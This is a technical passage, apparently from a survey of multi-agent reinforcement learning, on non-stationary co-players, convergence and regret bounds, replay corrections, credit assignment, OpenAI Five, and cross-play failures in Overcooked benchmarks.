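Setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to zero gives the fully optimistic rule. Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, so penalties still count, but a tenth as much as successes. With these values, the row agent's estimates against a random partner hover around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so row 1 now ranks first.

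In 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each, ordinary Q-learners finished on the best joint action of the climbing game 12.1% of the time, optimistic learners 95.8% and hysteretic learners 99.5%. A second game had two equally good joint actions worth 10, and a penalty of 100 if the two agents played parts of different ones. There, optimistic learners succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary Q-learners and 99.8% for hysteretic learners. Each optimistic learner valued both good actions at 10 and ignored the penalties, so it matched its partner only about half the time.

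Random rewards are harder for optimistic learners to handle. Suppose an action gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average reward is 7, but an optimistic learner will come to value it at 14, above a joint action that always gives 11. Wei and Luke tested this with versions of the climbing game in which some or all of the rewards varied randomly but kept their original averages. They tuned each method separately for each game and counted how many times in 10,000 runs the agents found the best joint action.

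| Method | Fixed rewards | Some random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Optimistic | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Wei and Luke's own lenient learner ignores most low rewards at first and gradually shifts to averaging all of them, because a low reward probably reflects a partner's exploration early on but is more likely to reflect the game itself later. Their method did much better than a fixed degree of optimism, although it still failed in about a tenth of the runs with fully random rewards.

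Deep Q-learning already tends to overestimate values, because it takes a maximum over estimates that contain errors. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) found that optimistic updates can make this worse and so fail to improve on the underlying method. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) points out that hysteretic learning also cannot guarantee the best joint policy when the same actions may lead to different next states. All of these learning rules assume that the co-player shares the learner's goal, whereas an opponent would keep punishing the action that the learner overrates.

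### Where convergence is guaranteed

Proofs of convergence exist for several classes of game, but most of them cover a particular algorithm, and few promise the best outcome.

- In repeated games with a shared reward, Claus and Boutilier argue that both independent and joint action learners settle on an equilibrium with probability approaching 1. Besides meeting Q-learning's usual conditions, the agents must let exploration fade to zero. The equilibrium may be the one worth 7 in the climbing game. Getting there can also take very long, because each move up the chain depends on exploration that is becoming rarer.
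- In cooperative games with many states, researchers have designed independent learners that provably reach the team's best joint policy, provided every agent sees the full state.
- In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, fictitious play converges. Each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. It is the averages that approach the equilibrium, and actual play may continue to cycle. Minimax-Q also converges in zero-sum Markov games, since its worst-case target does not move when the opponent's policy does.
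- In games with two players and two actions each, Papoudakis and colleagues report a proof by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser from 2010. It applies to a modified gradient method in which each player allows for the opponent's next step.
- In games with arbitrary rewards, Nash Q-learning aims directly at an equilibrium. Wei and Luke describe its conditions as very restrictive. One that suffices is that every state has a joint action that is best for everyone.

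Outside these classes, there is no general guarantee for agents that simply run Q-learning or gradient ascent at the same time. The xy game shows that plain gradient ascent can fail even in a zero-sum game with only one equilibrium.

### Learning from out-of-date experience

Deep Q-learning relies on a replay memory. The agent stores each transition (the state, its action, the reward and the next state) and trains on random samples from this memory, which stabilizes training and lets the agent reuse each experience many times. For a single agent in a fixed environment, old transitions are as useful as new ones. When other agents are also learning, an old transition may come from an induced environment that no longer exists, because their policies have since changed.

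In the earlier matching game, the partner drifts from playing A 90% of the time to 40%. If the learner's memory holds equal amounts of old and new experience, the average reward is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, so the learner keeps choosing A even though B now has the higher expected reward. Clearing the memory would fix the averages but lose the benefits of replay.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two corrections. The first, importance weighting, stores the probability with which the co-players chose their actions at the time. When the agent later trains on the transition, it multiplies the loss by

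(probability of those actions under the co-players' current policies) ÷ (probability when stored).

In the matching game, old rounds in which the partner played A get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and old rounds in which it played B get 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted average reward for A is then 0.4, the correct value. But the weights multiply across co-players, so if four partners had all changed in this way, a single transition could get a weight of 6⁴, or 1,296, and a few rare transitions would dominate the training. The method also requires access to the co-players' policies, and it is exact only when the agents see the full state.

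The second correction labels the old data without otherwise changing it. If the agent's value function took the co-players' policies as an input, it could learn a separate value for each, but those policies are neural networks with far too many parameters for this. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the memory contains only the sequence of policies that the co-players went through during training, so a label only needs to show where in that sequence a transition occurred. Their "fingerprint" adds two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time.

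They tested both ideas on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine on one side and saw only the area around that marine, while the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. Agents without replay memory did badly, and agents with ordinary replay did better in every case, despite the stale data.

Adding fingerprints greatly improved the results for networks that see only the current observation. Importance weighting helped these networks slightly, and combining the two brought no further gain. The researchers limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2 to control their variance, but late in training most weights were so small that few transitions contributed much. In their survey, Papoudakis and colleagues credit importance weighting with significantly better performance, which seems overstated given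 that fingerprints accounted for most of the improvement.

The corrections produced smaller gains for recurrent networks, which remember earlier observations, and neither helped them in the three-marine battles. Their memory already indicated roughly when in training an episode was recorded. An episode full of apparently random moves, for instance, must date from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by using a simple linear model to predict the exploration rate from the network's memory.

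These results are from 2017 and cover two small battles, with training runs of 2,500 episodes. A fingerprint identifies a stage of one particular training run, so it gives the agent no information about a partner from a different run.

### Noise from the other agents' choices

A gradient estimate can be poor even if the other agents' policies stay fixed. When many agents act at once, each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others happened to do. Lowe and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy gradient is estimated from a single sample of everyone's actions. They prove that the chance of a step pointing at least partly uphill is 0.5 to the power N. That is 25% for two agents, about 0.1% for ten, and roughly one in a million for twenty.

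In the proposition as stated, the agents receive a reward whenever all their actions match, but the proof uses a reward of 1 only when every agent chooses 1. The difference matters because under the stated reward, the true gradient at the starting point is exactly zero, since moving towards all ones and moving towards all zeros are equally attractive. Under the proof's reward, samples in which any agent chooses 0 earn nothing and produce no step. The chance of learning anything from a sample therefore falls exponentially with the number of agents, but the remaining samples do not push the agents the wrong way.

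Larger batches help, but the number of samples needed still doubles with every added agent. With ten agents, a batch of 1,024 samples has about a 63% chance of containing at least one success. Lowe and colleagues point out that the variance of the estimate falls as agents are added, but the average gradient falls faster. With ten agents, the signal is about one thirty-second of the noise. The problem is less severe in most real tasks, which give some reward for partial success, so the result applies mainly to rare, all-or-nothing team rewards and is not a general law about the number of agents.

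Lowe and colleagues also report a failure with only two agents. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target but cannot move, while a listener can move but doesn't know the target. After 25,000 episodes of training with five standard methods without shared information, the listener reached the target in 13.6% to 32.0% of episodes, depending on the method. It had typically learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks.

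The researchers suspect that the cause is an inconsistent gradient. A speaker that sends the right signal gets a poor reward if the listener goes the wrong way, and a listener has no reason to use the signals until they mean something. The situation resembles the climbing game, with moving to the middle of the landmarks as the safe third action. Their remedy was a centralised critic, which estimates value from every agent's observations and actions during training.

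### Unconnected agents that look coupled

Researchers often use statistical tests to check whether agents influence one another during training, but these tests can also fail. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) examines a common test based on transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's last action helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own last action predicts. To judge a value's significance, the test shuffles the first agent's actions 200 times and checks how often the shuffled versions score as high as the original.

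They applied the test to pairs of agents from separate training runs. Because these agents had never interacted, the true influence was zero and the test should have flagged about 5% of the pairs. Over full training runs of 12,000 rounds, it flagged 2,000 of 2,000 pairs in a social dilemma and 1,999 of 2,000 in a coordination game.

The cause was the agents' exploration rate, which fell from 100% to 2% during training. Early on, the agents in the social dilemma cooperated about half the time because they were acting at random, and later they rarely cooperated. If one agent has just cooperated, the round is probably an early one, so the other agent is more likely to cooperate next. Shuffling the actions destroys this shared information about time, so the real sequence always looks more predictive than the shuffled ones. Giving each agent its own rate of decline does not help, because both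 sequences still drift.

The same false positives can occur without learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis got them from random sequences of zeros and ones whose probabilities drifted over time, with no agents and no game. Training with a falling exploration rate creates this kind of drift by default. Papadopoulos and Psannis did not count how many published studies have made the mistake.

Analysing only the last 4,000 rounds, after exploration had levelled off, cut false positives to 61 of 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma but left 236 in the coordination game, more than twice the expected number. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time worked better across the two games, with false-positive rates of 5.25% and 5.50%, because it preserves the drift from one block to the next. But when the social dilemma had four learners instead of one, the rate under block shuffling rose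 to 9.8%. Block shuffling can also miss real influence that changes slowly. In a test where the influence changed gradually over training, it detected 43% of the affected pairs, while analysing only the last 4,000 rounds detected 58%.

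## Why does a long horizon make changing co-players harder to cope with?

A learner needs a lot of experience to connect an action with a reward that arrives much later. When its co-players are learning too, the older part of that experience reflects policies they no longer follow. The learner must either discard the older data and have too little left to distinguish the action's effect from noise, or keep it and get an outdated estimate.

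The earlier example of a noisy return shows how a longer horizon worsens this dilemma. With 1,000 noisy steps, the agent needed about 16,000 episodes to measure the effect of one early action that raised the return by 1. Suppose a partner's learning now lowers that effect by 0.0001 per episode. An estimate from 16,000 episodes uses data that are 8,000 episodes old on average, so it is about 0.8 too high. With 100 noisy steps, 1,600 episodes give the same precision, and the estimate is only about 0.08 too high. A horizon ten times as long makes this error ten times as large, even though the partner learns at the same speed.

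Bootstrapping reduces the noise but has a lag of its own. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, give an example with two steps per episode, in which the learner tries to keep its losses low and always reaches the same second-step state. With a million episodes, the opponent's behaviour makes the loss in that state 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. If the learner averages everything it has seen in that state, its estimate reaches only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the losses passed back to the first step total less than 100, while the real loss is 10,000.

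Giving recent episodes more weight shortens the lag, but it also leaves less data for averaging out noise. Liu and colleagues analyze an algorithm that restarts its learning every W episodes. Over K episodes, they estimate the loss from slow adaptation at about W and the loss from relearning at about K/√W. With a million episodes, the two losses balance at W = 10,000, where each is about 10,000. Changing W in either direction makes one of them larger.

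### How fast a useful pattern can wear away

Successful episodes often share a pattern, such as picking up a key before opening a door. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, calculates how long a learner can rely on such a pattern while a co-player keeps learning. The pattern's coverage is the fraction of successful episodes that contain it. The learner's policy stays fixed during the measurement, so any change in coverage comes from the co-player.

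The calculation starts with how much each update changes the peer's policy, measured in the state where the change is largest. If the peer played A with probability 0.90 and B otherwise, and now plays A with probability 0.89, the change is 0.01. (This measure is called total variation distance.) An episode of length H, counting the final state, has at most H − 1 moves, and the peer may act differently at each of them. The distribution of whole trajectories therefore shifts by at most

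ε = (H − 1) × (sum of the peer's policy changes so far).

Coverage counts only successful episodes, which makes the possible damage larger. If a fraction p₀ of episodes succeeded at the start, a shift of ε across all episodes can amount to a shift of ε/p₀ among the successes:

new coverage ≥ old coverage − ε/p₀.

This holds as long as ε is smaller than p₀ times the old coverage.

Suppose each update changes the peer's policy by at most 0.0005, half of all episodes succeed, and the pattern can lose 0.2 of its coverage before it stops being useful. At H = 11, each update can reduce coverage by up to 10 × 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so the pattern is guaranteed to last for 20 updates. At H = 101, each update can reduce coverage by up to 0.1, so the pattern is guaranteed to last for only 2. Long tasks also tend to have low success rates. If only 5% of episodes succeeded at H = 101, the pattern would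 not be guaranteed to last for even one update.

These numbers are the minimum time the pattern is guaranteed to last. It could last indefinitely if the peer changes only in states that don't matter, drifts back and forth, or stops learning. Still, some games come close to the worst case. In one of Malenfant's examples, the peer can divert the learner from its usual route at every step. With 100 chances, raising the probability of a diversion each time from 0 to 0.001 lowers the route's coverage by 0.095, close to the maximum loss of 0.101 that the bound allows.

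Malenfant tested the theory in a small corridor game with two routes to a goal. The upper route works only while the peer holds a switch and leaves a rock in place, and the lower route opens only after the peer clears the rock. In one experiment, the peer began by holding the switch and then learned by policy gradient. The upper-route pattern lost its required coverage after an average of 127.9 updates at a step size of 0.25, 33.0 at a step size of 1, and 9.6 at a step size of 4. Quadrupling the peer's step size cut the pattern's lifetime to roughly a quarter. In another experiment, both agents were Q-learners, and their preferred route changed about 126 times in 8,000 episodes. The successful episodes all had only the start and the goal in common.

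Longer corridors and additional peers shortened the pattern's lifetime, as the theory predicts. But the guaranteed minimum also fell further below the measured coverage. The smallest gap between them was 0.009 in a corridor of length 2 with one peer, and 0.289 in a corridor of length 8 with eight peers. The guarantee therefore exaggerates the harm done by a longer horizon in this game. Even at length 8, an episode had at most 27 moves, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps.

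A pattern can also persist but be of little use for planning. When the peer held the switch only 5% of the time and never cleared the rock, the agent still took the upper route in every successful episode. However, a fixed plan that followed this route and stopped after a few attempts succeeded only about 10% of the time, compared with 100% when the peer always held the switch.

Falling coverage might serve as an early warning that a policy is about to fail. Malenfant tested this with average precision, a score that is 1 when a signal ranks every impending failure above every non-failure. In a foraging game with learning partners, a decline in coverage scored 0.971 and a decline in return scored 0.743. This evidence is weak because it comes from eight pairings and Malenfant chose the measure after seeing results from the same pairings. The measure chosen in advance scored only 0.526. Coverage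 did better than the alternatives in two larger tests of 64 runs each, both with designs fixed in advance, but neither involved a learning peer. One used a simulated machine that sometimes barely responded to its controls, and the other used images with misleading cues.

### Opponents that can change in any way

Malenfant's guarantee relies on each update changing the peer only slightly. If an opponent can switch to any policy at any time, the experience needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

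Results of this kind measure a learner by its regret, which is how much more total reward the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over K episodes than the learner did, against the same sequence of opponent policies. A learner does well in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than K, because its average shortfall per episode then shrinks to zero.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that this can take an exponential number of episodes when the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. In the worst case, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

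min{ √(2ᴴK), K }.

The regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, until K reaches about 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in the game. This threshold is about a million episodes for a 20-step game and about a trillion for a 40-step game. The result holds even if each step has at most two states and the learner has at most two actions.

The proof uses a version of the combination lock in which the learner has to get every digit of a fixed, hidden code right. In the earlier lock task, a wrong digit sent the learner back to the start, but here it does not. In every episode, the opponent randomly decides which of the two states at each step means that the learner is still on the right path. The learner therefore cannot tell from the states how it is doing, and its only useful feedback is the reward at the end. With H digits, it has to search through 2ᴴ possible codes for the one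 that earns the reward.

Seeing the opponent's actions does not remove the problem. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove exponential lower bounds for two kinds of opponent whose actions are visible:

- An opponent that chooses at random, before each episode, among H policies that depend only on the current state. The regret is at least of the order of min{K, 2ᴴ}/H.
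- An opponent that never changes its policy but bases its actions on the whole history of the episode. The regret is at least of the order of min{K, 2ᴴ}.

In both cases, the learner is compared only with policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. The result for the unchanging opponent shows that change is not the only source of difficulty. An opponent with memory can make the game behave like a partially observable problem, which can require exponentially many episodes even if the opponent never changes.

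Learning is easier if the opponent reveals its entire policy after each episode. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm for this setting whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes K and only polynomially with the horizon H, even if the opponent's policies change arbitrarily and depend on history. However, the regret is still measured against policies that depend only on the current state.

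The exponential bound can apply again if the learner is also compared with policies that use the history. Suppose the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's final action, and the opponent chooses a random sequence of H actions before each episode. No learner can win more than half the time on average. But a policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, could recognise each past sequence from its first H − 1 actions and predict the last one, provided that K is much smaller than 2ᴴ. Liu, Wang and Jin's second algorithm avoids this problem if the opponent uses few enough distinct policies.

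Computation is a separate obstacle. Even if the learner knows the rules of the game, and the opponent picks its policies from a small, known set and reveals its choices, no algorithm can achieve low regret in polynomial time unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

These are all worst-case results. The opponents in the proofs randomise or use memory in ways designed to hide information, whereas a co-player in ordinary training usually changes gradually in response to its rewards. The bounds rule out an efficient method that works against every opponent, but they do not show that learning with a particular co-player will fail.

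### Less ambitious goals

One weaker goal is to earn at least the game's minimax value, the most a player can guarantee on average in a two-player zero-sum game whatever the opponent does. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves this without seeing the opponent's actions. Its regret, the total shortfall from the minimax value, grows as K^(2/3) over K episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero as K increases.

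The learner may give up a lot by settling for this goal. Liu, Wang and Jin describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays only rock for the first half of the rounds and only paper for the second half. Always playing paper would win the first half and tie the second. The equilibrium strategy earns zero on average, and so does a learner that achieves only the minimax value.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, propose an intermediate goal, which is to do as well as the learner could guarantee if, in each state, the opponent could choose only among the policies it used. Against an opponent that never changes, this means matching the best response. If the opponent switches policy L times over K episodes, their algorithm's regret grows at most as √(LK), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game. For a million episodes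 and nine switches, √(LK) is 3,000, while K^(2/3) is 10,000. The algorithm does not require the number of switches in advance.

In November 2026, the same group, Liu and colleagues, reached the square-root rate for arbitrary opponents. Their bound is on the order of H^(3/2) · S · √(AK), again ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and A is the number of the learner's actions. The bound now grows polynomially with the horizon, even if the opponent changes its policy in every episode. However, the algorithm is not practical because it may have to consider up to (HK + 1)^S candidate tables of future losses. With ten steps, ten states and a million episodes, that is about 10⁷⁰ tables. The remaining open problem is to find an efficient algorithm with the same guarantee.

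### Dividing a late reward among steps and agents

Agents on a team can also try to shorten the delay between an action and its reward. If a useful action brings a reward soon afterwards, the learner needs less experience to recognise its value, and less of that experience will be out of date. Methods such as RUDDER spread a late reward over the steps of an episode, but a team also has to work out which agent earned it. Counterfactual baselines do this by comparing an agent's action with what it might have done instead, but they don't divide credit over time.

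Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two tasks in a method called TAR², short for Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution. Agent i's reward at step t is

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R,

where R is the team's reward for the whole episode. The step weights add up to 1, and so do the agents' weights at each step. If a team earns 10, a step with weight 0.7 receives 7. An agent with a weight of 0.9 at that step receives 6.3, and its teammate receives 0.7.

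This should reduce the noise that teammates add to each agent's policy gradient. When all agents share one reward, the gradient's variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents if their contributions vary independently and by similar amounts.

A neural network learns the weights from past episodes. In a later version, *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), the network also uses the end of the episode, so the same action can earn different credit in a win than in a loss. The network is also trained to predict each agent's action, which helps it represent what happened during the episode.

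Both papers state that the method preserves the optimal policy, but the proof has a gap. The argument relies on potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ depends only on the state. These terms cancel from one step to the next, so they leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. But in the proof for TAR², Φ includes the return of the entire episode, which the current state does not determine, so the reward-shaping theorem doesn't apply as stated.

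Suppose an agent can lead its team to a return of 10, of which the weights assign it 20%, or to a return of 8, of which they assign it 60%. In the papers' formulation, the agent receives the original team reward plus its share, which comes to 12 for the first option and 12.8 for the second, so it prefers the worse result for the team. RUDDER avoids this problem because its single agent always keeps the episode's full return. TAR² preserves the team's total, but the fraction each agent receives can vary between episodes. Keeping that fraction the same in every episode, with no discounting, would preserve the optimal policy, because each agent's total reward would then be a fixed multiple of the team's return.

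TAR² performed well in experiments despite this gap. The 2024 paper tested it in a simplified StarCraft battle with five marines against six, where the team received its reward only at the end. TAR² outperformed the other ways of dividing the reward but did worse than training on the game's original hand-designed rewards, which arrive throughout the battle. In the 2025 paper, TAR² achieved higher returns than three earlier methods in all six tasks tested, three in football and three in battles. In football, it also matched or exceeded training on hand-designed rewards given at every step. Removing the requirement that the weights add up to 1 made training unstable.

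Teammates still change under TAR². Its network learns from stored episodes which actions matter, and an action that was valuable may become worthless when a teammate's policy changes. The experiments did not measure how quickly the weights adapt to such a change.

### OpenAI Five

In 2019, standard methods succeeded in a game with a far longer horizon than any of these experiments. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system chooses an action about every seventh of a second, so an episode has roughly 20,000 steps. Each hero sees only part of the map, and the reward for winning comes at the end.

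The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.99984, which corresponds to a time scale of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play. A reward 20,000 steps away keeps about 4% of its weight. The network had a memory, but training adjusted it using stretches of only 16 steps, about two seconds of play. Credit over longer spans therefore had to pass through the value estimates, whose errors could accumulate.

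Besides learning from wins and losses, the agents received rewards tied to events such as collecting resources, kills and deaths. Berner and colleagues report that these extra rewards were important for successful training. Hand-written rules handled some long-term decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items. The system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

The current policy played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. The older opponents kept some past strategies in the training data, while the large volume of new games meant the system did not have to rely on outdated experience. Each update used 1 to 3 million time steps. The machines sent in data from unfinished games every 256 steps, so the optimiser did not have to wait 45 minutes for a result. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used up to 1,536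 graphics processors to compute the updates alone.

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, or about 99% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

This success is consistent with the exponential lower bounds. Tian and colleagues point out that their bound does not apply to self-play, because the designer controls both players and neither is trying to make learning impossible for the other. In OpenAI Five, copies of one network also controlled all five heroes on a team, so the teammates changed at the same time and in the same way. A learner whose partners train separately has neither advantage. Berner and colleagues did not test every design choice separately because each experiment was so expensive, so their results do not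 show how much of the success came from the scale of training, the intermediate rewards or the mix of opponents.

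## Do trained policies still work with partners and opponents they did not train with?

OpenAI Five trained only against current and past copies of itself and still beat almost every human team it met. Many other policies do much worse with unfamiliar agents, for at least three reasons. A new partner can lead an agent into situations that never came up in training. Two agents may have learned conflicting conventions, such as opposite meanings for the same signal. An opponent can also search for a weakness that no agent exploited during training.

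### The cost of swapping partners

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured how much reward agents lose when paired with agents they did not train with. It used simple grid games in which two agents move around a map for 1,000 steps, each seeing only the area around it. In one of the games, laser tag, an agent earns a point each time it has hit the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced two agents that had learned together. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes for each pair.

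The results fill a square table called a joint-policy correlation matrix. The diagonal cells show the average reward of agents that trained together, and the other cells show the average reward of agents from different training runs. If D is the average on the diagonal and O is the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. On the smallest laser tag map, this is (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44 = 0.342, so agents earned 34.2% less reward on average when their partner came from another run of the same program.

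| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss with mixture training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(The published losses for the medium map do not match the published averages, which give 60.7% and 13.1%.)

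The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents see a smaller share of the map. There was almost no loss in the other two games, where the agents collect apples or walk to their destinations and hardly need to coordinate. An unfamiliar partner therefore does little harm if the agent's success doesn't depend on what the partner does.

The last column shows scores for agents that trained against mixtures of policies instead of a single changing partner. On the large map, these agents scored 15.90 with partners they had not trained with, compared with 5.71 for the independent learners. They scored lower with their own partners, 18.72 compared with 20.15. In pathfind, where there was almost no problem to fix, they scored 90.15 compared with 108.73.

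All the new partners in this experiment came from the same training method, so they were probably more alike than partners from different methods would be. The matrix also does not show why a pairing fails. An agent might do badly because its partner led it to an unfamiliar part of the map, or because the two had learned incompatible habits.

### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show how easily the first cause can be mistaken for the second. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. Each button has two light bulbs, and button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Both players earn 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can always win by guessing "cat" for even bulbs and "dog" for odd ones, whichever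 button Alice presses.

Ten pairs of agents trained with Q-learning, each with an Alice who presses a button and a Bob who sees which bulb lights up. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. If an Alice always presses button 3, her Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7. A new Alice who presses button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11, and Bob has learned nothing about those. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had seen every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

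The game would create a real clash of conventions if each button lit one particular bulb regardless of the animal. One pair might use button 0 for cats and button 1 for dogs, while another pair does the reverse. Each pair would earn 10 per round, but an Alice from one pair and a Bob from the other would lose 10 per round. Seeing more bulbs in training would not help Bob, because the bulb alone would no longer show which animal Alice saw.

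Gessler and colleagues then looked for the cause of failures in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup in a small kitchen. They trained ten agents by self-play, each with a copy of itself, and measured cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together.

To test whether unfamiliar states were to blame, they trained another ten agents with a method called state augmentation:

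- Before each round of training, the agents play in all possible pairings, and the program saves every tenth state.
- Each agent then trains with a copy of itself, but every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
- The process repeats ten times, with the same total amount of training as before.

The agents never train with a different agent, so they cannot develop shared conventions that way. The table gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

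| Kitchen layout | Standard training | Gap | State augmentation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, state augmentation closed 40%, 87% and 58% of the gap. Of these three, only Forced Coordination had its gap nearly closed, although the paper's introduction describes the gap as nearly closed across all layouts. Part of the remaining gap exists because self-play scores also rose. If the original self-play scores are used as the baseline, state augmentation recovered 86%, 90% and 78% of what the agents had lost by playing with partners they had not trained with.

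These results support the researchers' conclusion that much of the apparent coordination failure in Overcooked came from poor state coverage. However, state augmentation is more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents later used as test partners, and a designer who doesn't know the future partners cannot collect such states. The experiment also doesn't rule out the possibility that starting from a shared pool of states led the agents to develop similar habits.

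### When seeing more states is not enough

The new benchmark, OvercookedV2, makes the cooks depend on each other's signals. Agents see only two cells in each direction, and the recipe varies and is visible only near an indicator. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one costs 20, so a cook that ignores its partner and alternates between two recipes earns nothing on average. There are three types of layout, each in a simple and a harder version:

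- In grounded coordination, only one agent sees the recipe, and the other has to cook. The first can pay a small cost to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner.
- In test-time protocol formation, there is no such button, but the agents can see whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out what the partner's signals mean.
- In demo cook, the agents have neither a button nor feedback, and have to infer the recipe from what the partner cooks.

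Gessler and colleagues also tested other-play, a method that randomly swaps ingredient labels for each agent during training, so that signals based on a particular ingredient stop working. The designer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. The scores are again listed with self-play first, then cross-play.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play |
|---|---|---|---|
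| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 |

State augmentation helped a lot in the simple demo cook layout, but cross-play scores stayed below zero in the first four layouts. Agents trained by self-play had learned to signal the recipe with arbitrary actions, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Even after seeing an onion on that counter thousands of times, a cook may not know what a new partner means by it. When paired with new partners, some agents stalled and others kept delivering the wrong dish.

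No fixed interpretation of the signals works with every partner in the test-time layouts. Instead, a cook can guess, deliver a dish and use the result to interpret the next signal. If there are only two recipes and the partner signals consistently, the cook can work out the code after one wrong delivery. Gessler and colleagues concluded that this kind of adaptation would need fundamentally new methods.

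Language models have since done well on these layouts without a new learning algorithm. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a policy as a computer program and improve it by testing it with copies of itself. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. The researchers ran each of four leading models six times independently. Cross-play scores ranged from 120 to 218 across all six layouts. In the two test-time layouts, the programs could detect that a partner was not following the expected convention and switch to another.

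Memorised solutions probably do not explain these results. One of the models, GPT-6 Astra, could not name any of the six layouts, and the programs also did well in two layouts the researchers designed themselves. But separate runs of a language model have much more in common than networks trained separately from random weights. The runs draw on the same training text, which may lead them to the same idea of a sensible signal. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people also rely on shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers.

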